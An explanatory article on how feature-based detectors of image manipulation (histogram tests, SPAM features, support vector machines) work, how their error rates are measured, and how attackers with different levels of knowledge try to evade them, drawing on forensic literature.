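# Feature-Based Detection of Image Manipulation and How an Informed Attacker Evades It

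## What a manipulation detector decides and what an attacker wants

Image forensics seeks to determine how a digital image was made from the image alone, without a watermark or signature. Editing an image disturbs the relations between neighbouring pixels, usually too slightly for anyone to see. A manipulation detector is a program that measures those relations and sorts images into untouched and processed ones. Forensic examiners analyse evidence in this way, with guidance such as *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes consensus standards for the field. Journalists use forensic tools too, but the *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, advises them to use each tool as one part of a workflow and not to treat its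 result as a final answer on whether an image is real or fake.

Suppose an editor hides a bystander in a street photograph by pasting pavement over them. The seam shows faintly, so the editor removes it with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median value of the pixels around it. A detector for median filtering flags the picture because the filter makes adjacent pixels exactly equal more often. The editor then makes tiny changes to many pixels, chosen to lower the detector's score, and the picture passes. It looks the same as before, with the bystander still missing, but the statistics that the detector measures now resemble those of a photograph straight from the camera.

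### Processed does not mean false

The detector in this story responds to a median filter and has no information about the bystander. Photographers also use median filters for harmless reasons, mostly to remove noise. In *Counter-Forensics*, a book chapter that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, Böhme and Kirchner (2012) divide the making of an image into two steps. A device acquires the image, and then someone may process it. An unprocessed image is original. A processed image is no longer original, but it can still be authentic if it represents the same scene about as well as the original did. They write this condition as |dist(I, N) − dist(J, N)| < d, where N is the scene, I and J are the two images, dist measures how far an image's meaning lies from the scene, and d is a tolerance. They admit that meaning is hard to formalise and assume that it can be measured.

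Böhme and Kirchner propose at least three categories for practical use. Original images have had no processing, plausible images have had only legitimate processing, and manipulated images have had any other kind. Which processing is legitimate depends on the setting and on what is claimed about the image. Web publishers routinely shrink and compress pictures, whereas a glossy magazine may refuse any loss of quality from its photographers but still allow basic colour enhancement. In Böhme and Kirchner's example, a judge in a traffic accident case may well accept compressed photographs that a driver emailed to an insurer. But if a party then produces files and claims that they are the original raw ones, traces of compression in those files are suspicious.

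Researchers who build detectors use the words more narrowly. A pristine image is one that has not been processed since the camera produced it, and a manipulated image is one that has undergone the processing the detector looks for, whatever the reason. A denoised holiday snapshot can therefore count as manipulated, while an unprocessed photograph of a staged scene counts as pristine. SWGDE reserves "manipulation" for changes that lead to misrepresentation or misinterpretation, so an examiner who finds that an image was filtered must still determine whether the filtering misleads. A pristine image can also have a misleading caption. The Center for Information Technology Policy points out that a photo can come with accurate information about when and where someone took it and still not support the claim that accompanies it.

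Even the phrase "as the camera produced it" is imprecise. Modern cameras sharpen, denoise and compress images internally, and Böhme and Kirchner warn that this processing can look very similar to later editing. An editor can also print a doctored picture and photograph the print, which produces a file straight from a camera.

Experiments on these detectors return to the same few operations:

- Median filtering smooths and denoises, and can also conceal the traces of earlier processing.
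- Resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, which makes neighbouring pixels depend on each other, often in a pattern that repeats across the image.
- Contrast enhancement remaps brightness values to make detail stand out. Histogram equalization spreads them evenly over the available range, and the adaptive version does so separately for small regions of the picture.
- Double JPEG compression happens when someone opens a JPEG file, edits it and saves it as a JPEG again. JPEG converts blocks of 8 × 8 pixels into frequency coefficients and rounds them, and rounding twice leaves a recognisable pattern in their histogram.

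### Two hypotheses, two errors

The detector chooses between hypothesis H0, that the image is pristine, and hypothesis H1, that it is manipulated. A few papers number them the other way round. A false alarm occurs when the detector declares a pristine image manipulated, and a missed detection occurs when it declares a manipulated image pristine.

If an analyst knew how probable every image was under each hypothesis, the best rule would be a likelihood-ratio test: declare image I manipulated when

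P₁(I) / P₀(I) > τ

where P₀(I) and P₁(I) are the probabilities of observing I under H0 and H1, and τ is a threshold. A higher τ gives fewer false alarms and more missed detections. The trouble is that nobody knows these probabilities. The set of possible images is far too large and varied to sample, and good forgeries are slow manual work, so researchers have few of them to learn from.

Working detectors get around this with a simplified model of images. They reduce each image to a feature vector, which is a list of statistics. The SPAM features, for example, are 686 numbers that record how often particular differences between neighbouring pixels occur together in a run. A classifier then learns from examples to separate the vectors of pristine images from those of manipulated ones. Böhme and Kirchner conclude that a forensic algorithm can only be as good as its image model, and that a more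 restricted model makes the attacker's job easier. An attacker has to repair only the statistics that the detector measures and can leave any others wrong.

A verdict of H1 is also stronger than a verdict of H0, because H1 rests on a trace that the detector found, while H0 means only that it found none of the traces it looks for. SWGDE similarly tells examiners that they cannot prove an image is unaltered, though a thorough examination can show that alteration is unlikely. It advises working from a series of images or from video, because a skilled editor can alter a single still in ways that a trained examiner will not detect.

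### What counts as a successful attack

Counter-forensics is any method meant to make a forensic analysis fail. The editor of the street photograph wants a missed detection and gets it with an evasion attack, which changes a manipulated image after the detector has been trained. *Machine Learning Techniques for Image Forensics in Adversarial Setting* (Nowroozi, doctoral thesis, University of Siena, 2020) calls this an integrity violation, in which the attacker gets a bad image accepted as a good one. Other attackers might corrupt the training data instead, which security researchers call poisoning, or provoke errors of every kind until the detector is useless. Nowroozi finds that the large majority of published attacks on forensic detectors are evasion attacks.

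Böhme and Kirchner say exactly when a detector is vulnerable. Let decide(I) be the class that the detector assigns to image I. The detector is vulnerable if, for a given image I, there is some processing operation, attack, with J = attack(I) and decide(J) ≠ decide(I), subject to two constraints:

1. I and J are semantically equivalent.
2. The attacker has a non-negligible probability of finding the operation within a given bound on computation.

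Both constraints are needed. Without the semantic constraint, an editor could defeat any detector by replacing the forgery with an untouched photograph of something else. The computational constraint matters because some of the vast number of pictures that look like the forgery would almost certainly pass the detector, but they are a threat only if someone can find one.

The semantic constraint requires the attacked picture to keep the meaning of the forgery, in which the bystander is gone, rather than that of the original photograph. In experiments, researchers usually measure distortion, which is how much the attack changed the pixel values, as a proxy for change in meaning. An attacker can also combine the forgery and the attack in one step, for instance by smoothing the seam with a variant of the filter that never leaves the telltale trace. Böhme and Kirchner call this an integrated attack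 and include it in the same definition.

So far this concerns one particular detector. Böhme and Kirchner also define a much stronger kind of success, against every possible detector at once. Let Q₀ be the distribution of the images among which the attacker wants to hide, and Q₁ the distribution of the attacked images. The attack is ε-reliable if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how well one can tell two distributions apart, satisfies

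Σ Q₀(I) log( Q₀(I) / Q₁(I) ) ≤ ε

with the sum running over all images. At ε = 0 the distributions are identical and no analysis of the image can help. The attacker cannot compute this quantity any more than the analyst can, since both lack the distributions. An attack that beats today's detector may therefore fail against next year's, and Böhme and Kirchner describe the whole contest as a competition for the better image model.

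### Robustness and security

A detector can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Images get compressed, shrunk and re-saved as people share them, and each step can erase the faint traces a detector relies on. Böhme and Kirchner define robustness as a detector's reliability under legitimate processing, and security as its reliability when someone has deliberately concealed illegitimate processing.

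The same operation can test either a detector's robustness or its security. Recompression tests robustness when a messaging service applies it to every picture, and security when an editor applies it to a forgery to hide the filter. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) distinguishes the two cases by why someone chose the operation and what they knew about the detector, and warns that mixing them produces a number that describes neither ordinary use nor security.

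An attacker who exploits weak robustness only has to push the image anywhere outside the region that the detector labels manipulated. Heavy compression often does that without any knowledge of the detector, but the coarse, low-quality file it produces can hardly pass for an original. An attacker who exploits weak security moves the image in a chosen direction, just past the detector's decision boundary, and can keep the picture sharp.

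Papers that introduce a new detector mostly report how its performance drops as JPEG quality falls. Böhme and Kirchner accept this as a fair indication of average reliability, but it leaves out the worst case, in which an attacker deliberately chooses how to degrade the image. A detector that fails under ordinary recompression is insecure, since an attacker can recompress too, but passing that test is not enough to make it secure.

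### How much the attacker knows

Any claim that a detector is secure must therefore specify the attacker. In *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, Barni, Stamm and Tondi (2018) write a detector as φ(L, X; D), where L is the algorithm's type, structure and parameters, X is the feature space, and D is the training data. Attackers differ in how many of these they know.

An attacker with only a vague idea of the detector falls back on laundering, which is general processing such as added noise, recompression, resampling or filtering that is not tailored to any particular detector. Laundering is crude but easy to carry out, and the attacker can control the damage to the picture more easily than with many more sophisticated methods.

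An attacker who knows only the feature space X can attempt a universal attack, one that works against every detector using those features, whatever its L. For example, a detector that uses only the histogram of brightness values cannot distinguish a manipulated image from a pristine one with the same histogram, no matter which classifier it uses.

Often the attacker knows X and the type of classifier but lacks some parameters or the training data. They can guess the missing parts, train a surrogate detector on images they collect themselves, and attack that, hoping that the result also fools the real detector. Researchers call this property transferability. Barni and colleagues caution that it is not guaranteed, because standard machine-learning classifiers are sensitive to differences between training sets, so the surrogate's decision boundary may differ from the real detector's.

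An attacker with perfect knowledge has L, X and D. The attacker then needs to find the image closest to the forgery among all those that φ assigns to H0. This optimisation problem may still be hard to solve.

Some attackers fall between these levels. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) consider an attacker who knows the architecture, the training data and the full set of candidate features, but not which of those features the analyst randomly chose. They also assume that the attacker cannot submit images to the detector and see its verdicts. This assumption matters because an attacker who can query a detector freely may learn where its decision boundary lies without knowing how it works.

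### An investigation and a courtroom

Which attacker is realistic depends on what the analysis is for. In *Threat Models and Games for Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, Barni and Tondi (2017) distinguish investigations, where the forensic result guides the next step, from court cases, where someone has to defend the result. They argue that the attacker's goals and actions are very different in the two.

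During an investigation, the detector's output is a lead, and investigators can check a suspicious result against other evidence before relying on it. The editor of the street photograph succeeds if the picture attracts no attention. The editor may never learn which detector the police ran, so laundering or a surrogate attack seems the most likely approach.

In court, the other side's lawyers and experts can challenge the detection method itself, and the method is hard to keep secret. Böhme and Kirchner point out that evidence leading to a conviction has to withstand scrutiny by independent experts, who would learn the technique in the process. It is therefore sensible to assume that attackers know a lot about any detector that produces courtroom evidence, although an expert who learns the features and the type of classifier does not necessarily obtain the training data.

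An opponent in court can also leave the image alone and challenge the examiner. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) prepares examiners for challenges to their qualifications, analysis, reasoning and lack of a statistical model. United States federal courts and most states weigh expert testimony by the Daubert standard, which considers factors such as whether the technique has been tested, whether the relevant scientific community accepts it, and whether it has a known error rate. Judges may treat these as guidelines, but SWGDE tells examiners to expect a direct question about the error rate. An examiner who relies on a manipulation detector can answer with its rates of false alarms and missed detections on a set of test images. If nobody tried to disguise the edits in those images, the rates are a poor guide to how the detector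 performs on a picture whose editor had a reason to disguise them.

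## From pixels to features to a verdict

The error rates that an examiner quotes in court measure how often a chain of calculations, which starts with a picture's pixel values and ends with a yes or a no, gives the wrong answer. For the editor's street photograph, we assume for simplicity that the editor ran the median filter over the whole picture and not only along the seam. In grey, the photograph is a grid of whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The features below use these grey levels, or the brightness channel if the photograph is in colour.

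### Peaks and gaps in a histogram

The simplest features count grey levels. A histogram records how many pixels have each level, and statisticians call it a first-order statistic because it treats every pixel separately. *Forensic Detection of Image Tampering Using Intrinsic Statistical Fingerprints in Histograms* (Stamm and Liu, 2009) starts from the observation that an unaltered photograph has a smooth histogram. If many pixels have level 120, some will have 119 and some 121. Neighbouring levels have similar counts because real scenes have gradual shading, the sensor adds noise, and a pixel on the border between two surfaces records a mixture of both.

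Contrast enhancement destroys this smoothness because it has to turn whole numbers into whole numbers. Take the curve

T(l) = 255 × (l / 255)^0.5

which brightens shadows and is one case of what photographers call gamma correction. It sends level 1 to 15.97 and level 2 to 22.58, which the software rounds to 16 and 23. No pixel can land on 17 to 22, so the histogram has a gap there. Among the highlights the same curve squeezes levels together. Levels 200 and 201 both become 226, level 202 alone becomes 227, and levels 203 and 204 both become 228. If the photograph had about 1,000 pixels at each of those levels, it now has about 2,000 at 226, 1,000 at 227 and 2,000 at 228.

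An examiner can look for these peaks and gaps without knowing which curve the editor used. Stamm and Liu reduce them to one number by taking the Fourier transform of the histogram, which separates its slow changes from its abrupt ones. A smooth histogram has almost no abrupt component. Their measure is

F = (1/N) Σ |G(k)|, summed over k from c to 128

where N is the number of pixels, G is the transform, and c is the frequency above which a change counts as abrupt. In a small trial, the highest cutoff they tried (c = 112) worked best. The detector declares contrast enhancement when F reaches a threshold. An overexposed sky needs special treatment, because it piles pixels up at 255 and produces a spike in a perfectly untouched photograph, so Stamm and Liu first taper the histogram to zero at both ends. In their tests the method could catch 99% of enhanced images while flagging about 3% of pristine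 ones or fewer. They also run it on separate regions of a picture, which can expose a pasted object whose contrast someone adjusted, provided the region holds enough pixels to give a meaningful histogram.

Counting works on JPEG files too, with frequency coefficients in place of grey levels. JPEG software divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. Suppose someone saves a picture with a step of 5 for some frequency, opens it, and saves it again with a step of 3. After the first save, the coefficient can only be 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and so on. Dividing by 3 and rounding gives 0, 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the values 1, 4 and 6 are missing. If the first step was 2 instead, 2 and 4 both become 1, only 6 becomes 2, and 8 and 10 both become 3, which produces peaks at the odd values. Opening the file between saves rounds the pixels, which blurs the pattern somewhat. A picture saved only once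 has neither the gaps nor the peaks.

Histograms are of little use for detecting median filtering. A histogram contains no information about where pixels are, so shuffling a photograph's pixels would leave its histogram unchanged. The median filter gives each pixel a value that the pixel or one of its neighbours already had, and the overall mix of grey levels barely changes. Detecting the filter requires features that describe how neighbouring pixels relate.

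### Why differences and not pixel values

Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010) explain why counting pairs or triples of neighbouring pixels works badly in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix*, which introduced the SPAM features. There are 65,536 possible pairs of grey levels and more than 16 million triples, but a 512 × 512 test image has only 262,144 pixels. Counts of rare combinations, such as a black pixel next to a white one, are therefore mostly noise. The counts also depend heavily on what the picture shows.

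In a plot of neighbouring pixel pairs from about 10,700 photographs, the common pairs form a ridge along the line where the two values match, because adjacent pixels tend to be nearly equal. The cross-section of that ridge is almost the same at every brightness, except among very bright pixels. The difference between two neighbours is therefore nearly independent of their brightness, so an analyst can keep only the difference. This reduces 65,536 possible pairs to 511 possible differences.

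Subtraction also suppresses the scene. The differences are close to zero across a plain wall or a clear sky, and the residual is mostly noise and traces of processing. Pevný and colleagues tried more elaborate filters, including two denoising filters, but none gave consistently better results than simple subtraction.

### Building the 686 features

Start with one direction, left to right. The difference at row i and column j is

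D(i, j) = I(i, j) − I(i, j+1)

where I(i, j) is the grey level at that position. If a row of the photograph reads 10, 12, 13, 13, 12, its differences are −2, −1, 0 and 1.

The SPAM features cover only differences from −T to T, with T = 3, because small differences are common enough for their statistics to be estimated reliably even from a small image. Pevný and colleagues present this as a restriction to pixel pairs near the ridge. *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection...* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2019) describes it as truncation, in which a difference of 9 counts as 3. The row above needs no truncation.

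The next step groups successive differences in threes. The row gives two triplets, (−2, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). Each of the three differences can take seven values, so there are 7³ = 343 possible triplets. A 512 × 512 image contains about 260,000 triplets in one direction, an average of roughly 760 for each possible triplet.

What goes into each cell depends on whose definition one follows. In the original paper the cells are conditional probabilities. Pevný and colleagues treat the differences as a second-order Markov chain, a process in which the next value depends on the previous two, and define

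M(u, v, w) = Pr( next difference is w | previous two were u and then v )

with the entry set to zero if u and v never occur in succession. In the example row, the run −2, −1 occurs once and a 0 follows it, so M(−2, −1, 0) = 1. Barni and colleagues speak of co-occurrences instead, which are joint statistics of the whole triplet. As a joint frequency the same entry would be 1/2, because (−2, −1, 0) is one of two triplets in the row. The choice affects how much rare patterns count. A conditional probability can be large even when its starting pair appears only a few times in the picture, while a joint frequency for a rare triplet is always small.

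The analyst repeats the calculation in eight directions: right, left, up, down and along the four diagonals. Reading the example row from right to left gives differences of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and hence the triplets (−1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2). Pevný and colleagues assume that a mirrored or flipped photograph has the same statistics as the original. They therefore average the four horizontal and vertical tables into one and the four diagonal tables into another. Two tables of 343 cells make

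2 × 7³ = 686

features, and this list of 686 numbers is all that the classifier receives about the street photograph.

Pevný and colleagues chose the range of 3 and the grouping in threes after comparing them with versions that model only pairs of successive differences, with 162 features for T = 4 and 578 for T = 8. Widening the range did not improve accuracy, probably because large differences add many features and little information. Modeling triplets instead of pairs improved accuracy on every set of images, even though it produced the most features.

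### How each operation shifts the counts

A median filter removes isolated spikes and leaves runs of equal pixels, so triplets full of zeros become more common. In the row 12, 12, 16, 13, 13, 9, 13, the spikes are 16 and 9. Replacing each of the five inner pixels with the median of itself and its two neighbours changes them from 12, 16, 13, 13, 9 to 12, 13, 13, 13, 13. Their differences change from −4, 3, 0, 4 to −1, 0, 0, 0, and the truncated triplets change from (−3, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 3) to (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A real median filter uses a square window but has the same effect.

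Li, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of Image Operations Based on Steganalytic Features*, measured this kind of shift on 10,000 photographs. For each pixel, they calculated the differences from its left and right neighbours and plotted how often each combination occurred. If both differences are positive, the pixel is brighter than both neighbours, and if both are negative, it is darker. Median filtering removed most of these local peaks and dips.

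Averaging and Gaussian blurring concentrated the differences between neighboring pixels near zero. Sharpening and histogram equalization made large differences more frequent, as did gamma correction to a lesser degree. The curve from the histogram example widens the gap between levels 1 and 2 from one step to seven, but maps levels 200 and 201 to the same value. Contrast enhancement therefore changes the SPAM features as well as the histogram.

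Resizing also leaves a pattern in the differences between neighbouring pixels. If software widens the row 10, 14, 12 by inserting averages, the row becomes 10, 12, 14, 13, 12. The original differences of −4 and 2 each split into two equal halves, giving −2, −2, 1, 1. Practical software often uses more complicated weights and always rounds, so the repetition is less exact, but neighbouring differences remain related in a way that a camera would not produce. Li and colleagues found that scaling and rotation made large differences rarer, as blurring does, but the plots had a different shape. The shape of the plot can therefore help a classifier identify the operation as well as detect it.

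### Why tools for finding hidden messages work here

Pevný and colleagues designed SPAM features to detect steganography rather than forgeries. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking file, and their main target was a method that hides bits by randomly raising or lowering pixel values by 1. In a finished photograph, noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels because of the camera's colour interpolation, denoising and filtering. Hiding a message this way changes pixels independently of their neighbours, which weakens the correlation.

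A forensic analyst faces an easier version of this problem, at least in that image processing changes an image more than steganography does. Li and colleagues compared the two on their 10,000 photographs. Two steganographic methods, at a high message length, changed about 9% and 10% of the pixels, each by exactly 1 level and mostly in textured areas, where statistical models are weakest. Image-processing operations changed at least 68% of the pixels on average, in both smooth and textured areas, and often by far more than 1 level. In one example image, a small median filter changed some pixels by as much as 108 levels.

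The amount of change is only part of the explanation. A hidden message weakens the dependence between neighbouring pixels, while blurring, median filtering and enlargement strengthen it. The same features can detect both because they describe the whole profile of small differences, and a classifier can learn a departure from the normal profile in either direction. According to Li and colleagues, Kirchner and Fridrich used SPAM features to detect median filtering in 2010, the year the journal paper on the features came out.

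### A version with fifty features

Researchers have built many variants on the same plan. In 2023 Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues, in *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier...*, used one with only 50 features. In place of simple subtraction it applies the filter [1, −3, 3, −1], which multiplies four successive pixels by those weights and adds the results. The filter gives zero wherever brightness changes steadily or along a simple curve. The row 10, 12, 13, 13, 12 is such a curve, and both of its residuals are zero:

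10 − 36 + 39 − 13 = 0 and 12 − 39 + 39 − 12 = 0

The row with two spikes, 12, 12, 16, 13, 13, 9, 13, gives 11, −10, 7 and −12.

Lorch and colleagues then divide each residual by 4.5, round it, and truncate at T = 1, so every residual becomes −1, 0 or 1. The spiky row becomes 1, −1, 1, −1. After median filtering, the five inner pixels leave residuals of −1 and 0, which both become 0. Using only three values limits the number of possible runs, so this variant can count runs of four residuals, of which there are 3⁴ = 81.

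They compute these counts along rows and along columns, for residuals from a horizontal filter and from a vertical one, and scale each of the four tables to sum to 1, so the entries are joint frequencies. By symmetry, they treat a run, its reverse and its sign-flipped copies as the same pattern, which reduces the 81 patterns to 25. Lorch and colleagues combine the two tables in which the filter and the run have the same direction, and the two in which they are at right angles, which gives 2 × 25 = 50 features. Unlike the 686-feature version, these features don't distinguish between differences of 1, 2 and 3, but they describe a longer stretch of each row.

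### The support vector machine

A classifier turns an image's 686 SPAM features into a verdict, and the standard choice is a support vector machine (SVM). Its training data are easy to make, because a researcher can run a median filter over thousands of photographs in an afternoon. Each photograph then has a filtered copy, so differences between the two groups of feature vectors come from the filter and not from the subject matter.

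Pevný and colleagues paired each picture with a copy carrying a hidden message and put both members of a pair in the same set, either training or test. If a pair were split, the classifier would be tested on pictures nearly identical to ones it was trained on, and its results could be misleading.

Once trained, the SVM scores a new image by comparing its feature vector x with the training vectors. Barni and colleagues give the score as

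d(x) = Σ yᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where xᵢ is the feature vector of training image i. In the usual convention yᵢ is +1 if that image was manipulated and −1 if it was pristine. The weight αᵢ lies between 0 and a limit C. Training sets it to zero for most images that are easy to classify, and the images with non-zero weights are the support vectors from which the method takes its name. The kernel K measures similarity, and b is a constant. A positive score means H1, manipulated, and a negative one means H0, pristine.

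For the kernel, Pevný and colleagues use the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

K(xᵢ, x) = exp( −γ ‖xᵢ − x‖² )

The kernel equals 1 when the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter γ sets how quickly it falls, and a larger γ makes the kernel narrower.

Suppose the street photograph lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from one manipulated example and 0.3 from one pristine example, both examples have weight 1, and b is 0. With γ = 1 the similarities are 0.905 and 0.741, so the score is 0.164 and the verdict is H1. With γ = 10 they are 0.368 and 0.050, and the score rises to 0.318. With γ = 100 both similarities are close to zero and the score is about 0.00005. The examples then barely affect the score, and even a slightly negative b would flip the verdict.

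A very narrow kernel therefore lets the SVM fit its training images closely, but its verdict on an image that differs a little from them depends on the constant b. A very wide kernel makes the boundary so smooth that it may miss real structure. The limit C involves a similar trade-off, since a high value penalises errors on the training images more heavily and tends to produce a more complicated boundary. Pevný and colleagues choose both values by five-fold cross-validation. For each pair of values on a fixed grid, they split the training images into five parts, train on four, measure the error on the fifth, and rotate through all five. They keep the pair with the lowest error.

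The resulting boundary is a curved surface in a 686-dimensional space. Every small change to a pixel alters a few triplet counts, which moves the image slightly through that space and raises or lowers d(x).

### Rich models and ensembles

A single kind of residual captures only some of the dependencies between neighbouring pixels, so steganography researchers began computing many kinds at once. DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a software collection from Jessica Fridrich's group at Binghamton University, includes the spatial rich model (SRM), which has 34,671 features in 106 submodels. The submodels use different filters, each covering a pixel and several of its neighbours, to capture different dependencies.

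Training an SVM on so many features is slow. The laboratory's alternative is an ensemble classifier, which trains many simple linear classifiers on random subsets of the features and combines their votes. According to DDE Lab's notes on the software, its advantage is speed. The notes also report that its accuracy equals or slightly exceeds that of a linear SVM, but is sometimes slightly below that of an SVM with a Gaussian kernel when the best boundary is curved. The later paper *Is ensemble classifier needed for steganalysis in high-dimensional feature spaces?* reports that a single linear classifier can perform as well as the ensemble if its training includes a suitable penalty on complexity.

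The size of the feature set constrains the choice of classifier. Barni and colleagues chose the 686 SPAM features for their forensic detector because they wanted a set rich enough to register several kinds of manipulation but small enough for SVMs. Much of the research on attacking and defending manipulation detectors relies on this compromise.

### One feature set for eleven operations

Stamm and Liu's histogram test responds to contrast enhancement, so it would be the wrong tool for the street photograph. An examiner relying on such targeted tests would need one for every operation, and would have to either know which to run or run them all. In their journal article *Identification of Various Image Operations Using Residual-Based Features* (2018), Li and colleagues sought to replace these tests with a single set of residual-based features.

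One study made eleven processed copies of each of 10,000 greyscale photographs, using gamma correction, histogram equalization, sharpening, four smoothing filters (including the median filter), scaling, rotation, and two kinds of compression, with randomly chosen settings. Together with "original", these operations gave twelve possible answers. The study trained a separate ensemble classifier for each of the 66 pairs of answers and chose the answer with the most votes. With SRM features, this method was right about 98% of the time, against about 90% with a combination of six feature sets that other researchers had designed for particular operations.

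The comparison of single tests supports general features more clearly. A feature set designed for median filtering also detected other smoothing filters, but did little better than chance on gamma correction. When Li and colleagues removed the resampling features from the combined set, its detection of scaling dropped by more than ten percentage points. An examiner who uses targeted features has to design new ones for every new operation, whereas one who uses SRM features only has to supply new training examples.

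Some aspects of the experiment make the result look better than it should. Each copy had undergone only one operation from a known list, so the classifier was not tested on pictures that had been filtered, then shrunk and compressed. Nor was it tested on operations outside the list, which it would have to give one of its twelve labels anyway. Li and colleagues had also reduced the "originals" to half size to remove the traces of colour interpolation. Their classifier therefore learned to distinguish pictures that had been shrunk once from pictures that had been processed further, and a real camera file, with its interpolation traces intact, might resemble neither.

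The operations also covered the whole image, whereas the editor in the earlier example filtered only the seam. If the seam takes up 1% of the picture, only about 1% of the triplets can change, and the other 99% keep the averages close to normal. Li and colleagues left small patches to future work. An examiner can compute the features block by block, but each block has fewer pixels, so its counts are noisier.

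Neural networks, which learn their own filters from training images, have since taken over much of this work. Two members of the same team turned to them early. In *Image Processing Operations Identification via Convolutional Neural Network*, Chen, Li and Luo (2017) argue that effective features for some operations are hard to design by hand. DDE Lab's software list shows the same shift, with hand-designed sets up to 2016 and mostly neural networks after that. In 2023, Lorch and colleagues wrote that neural networks were well on their way to replacing hand-designed features. They still used SPAM features, both to compare their results with earlier work and because these features resisted evasion better than learned ones in their tests. They compute their 50 features with a small neural network whose weights are fixed in advance, which produces exactly the same numbers as the ordinary calculation.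 A learned detector can have the same kind of layers, but training sets its weights.

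## Measuring error with and without an attacker

A support vector machine normally classifies an image as manipulated when its score is above zero, but an examiner can change that threshold. Raising it lowers the risk of accusing an honest photographer, but the detector will miss more filtered pictures.

### Errors at one threshold and at all of them

At any given threshold, a detector has a false alarm rate, P_fa, measured over the pristine images, and a missed detection rate, P_md, measured over the manipulated ones. Barni and colleagues combine them in an average,

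P_e = 0.5 P_fa + 0.5 P_md

and if a test set has equally many images of each class, accuracy is simply 1 − P_e.

Papers label hypotheses and errors differently, so comparing them requires checking their definitions. Chen and colleagues number the hypotheses the other way round, so their H0 is that the image is manipulated. Lorch and colleagues use "missed detection" for a pristine image that the detector rejects, which is usually called a false alarm.

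Suppose three pristine images score −2, −1 and 0.5, and three median-filtered ones score 0.2, 1 and 2. With the threshold at 0, the detector catches all three filtered images and raises one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes the false alarm but makes the detector miss one filtered image. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of manipulated images caught, 1 − P_md, against P_fa for every possible threshold.

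The area under the ROC curve summarises the curve in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated image scores higher than a randomly chosen pristine one. The example has nine pairs of a manipulated and a pristine image, and the manipulated image scores lower in only one of them (0.2 against 0.5), so the area is 8/9, or 0.89. An area of 1 means that some threshold separates the two classes perfectly, and an area of 0.5 is no better than chance.

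A high area under the ROC curve does not guarantee a good threshold. Von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, ran twelve detectors of AI-generated images on 9,115 ordinary smartphone photographs. They set each threshold where the two error rates were equal on a set of test images. One detector, UnivFD, flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs when the test set contained older generated images and 39.1% when it contained recent ones.

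Choosing a better threshold can help. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports substantial gains from adding one learned correction to a detector's scores, which is the same as moving the threshold. But this works only if manipulated or generated images still tend to score higher than authentic ones. UnivFD's area on the recent images was 0.600, which is too low for any threshold to make it a good detector.

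### How common manipulated images are

Suppose a picture agency runs a median-filter detector on 10,000 submissions, of which 1% have been filtered. The detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and a missed detection rate of 10%. It flags 90 of the 100 filtered pictures, but also 495 of the 9,900 pristine ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged pictures, about 15%, have been filtered.

In general, if a fraction π of the images is manipulated, the share of flagged images that really are manipulated is

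π(1 − P_md) / [ π(1 − P_md) + (1 − π)P_fa ]

In the example from *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, cutting false alarms to 1% raises the share of flagged images that are manipulated from 15% to about 48%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that, for a defence with the same detection and false-alarm rates, the share falls to 8.3% if only one image in a thousand is manipulated. The area under the ROC curve is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common manipulated images are.

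The share of images that are AI-generated can change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble whose false alarm rate is 9.4 times higher. If 1% of images were generated, 57% of the single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's. The paper advises practitioners to set their thresholds based on the share of generated images they expect in their own data.

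Photographs contested in court differ from routine submissions. If half of them were manipulated, the agency's detector would be right about 95% of the time when it flagged one. To say how likely it is that a particular flagged photograph is manipulated, an examiner therefore needs both the detector's two error rates and an estimate of how common manipulation is among similar photographs. That estimate is hard to get.

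### Near-perfect results on one collection of photographs

Detectors that combine SPAM features with an SVM are very accurate when no attacker is trying to evade them. Chen and colleagues took 2,000 photographs from RAISE, a public collection of raw images for forensic research, shrank them by a factor of four and converted them to greyscale. They trained on 1,400 of the photographs, each paired with a manipulated copy, and tested on the other 600. Separate detectors for adaptive histogram equalization and for median filters with windows of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels raised no false alarms and missed no manipulated images. Only 59 to 71 of the 2,800 training examples became support vectors, which suggests that the SVMs had not simply memorised their examples.

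With zero errors in 600, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/600, or 0.5%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. If the false alarm rate were 0.5% and 1% of images were manipulated, about a third of the flagged images would be pristine, even if the detector never missed a manipulation.

Barni and colleagues used a larger set of 7,997 RAISE photographs, with 5,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing the SVM's settings and 1,997 for testing. Their detectors for enlargement by a factor of 1.3, a 3 × 3 median filter and adaptive histogram equalization each had an area under the ROC curve of 1. In a different laboratory, Lorch and colleagues tested the 50-feature variant on 512 × 512 patches from about 1,000 RAISE photographs, keeping all patches from one photograph in the same set. Their SVM correctly classified every test patch for enlargement and blurring, and 99.98% for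 median filtering.

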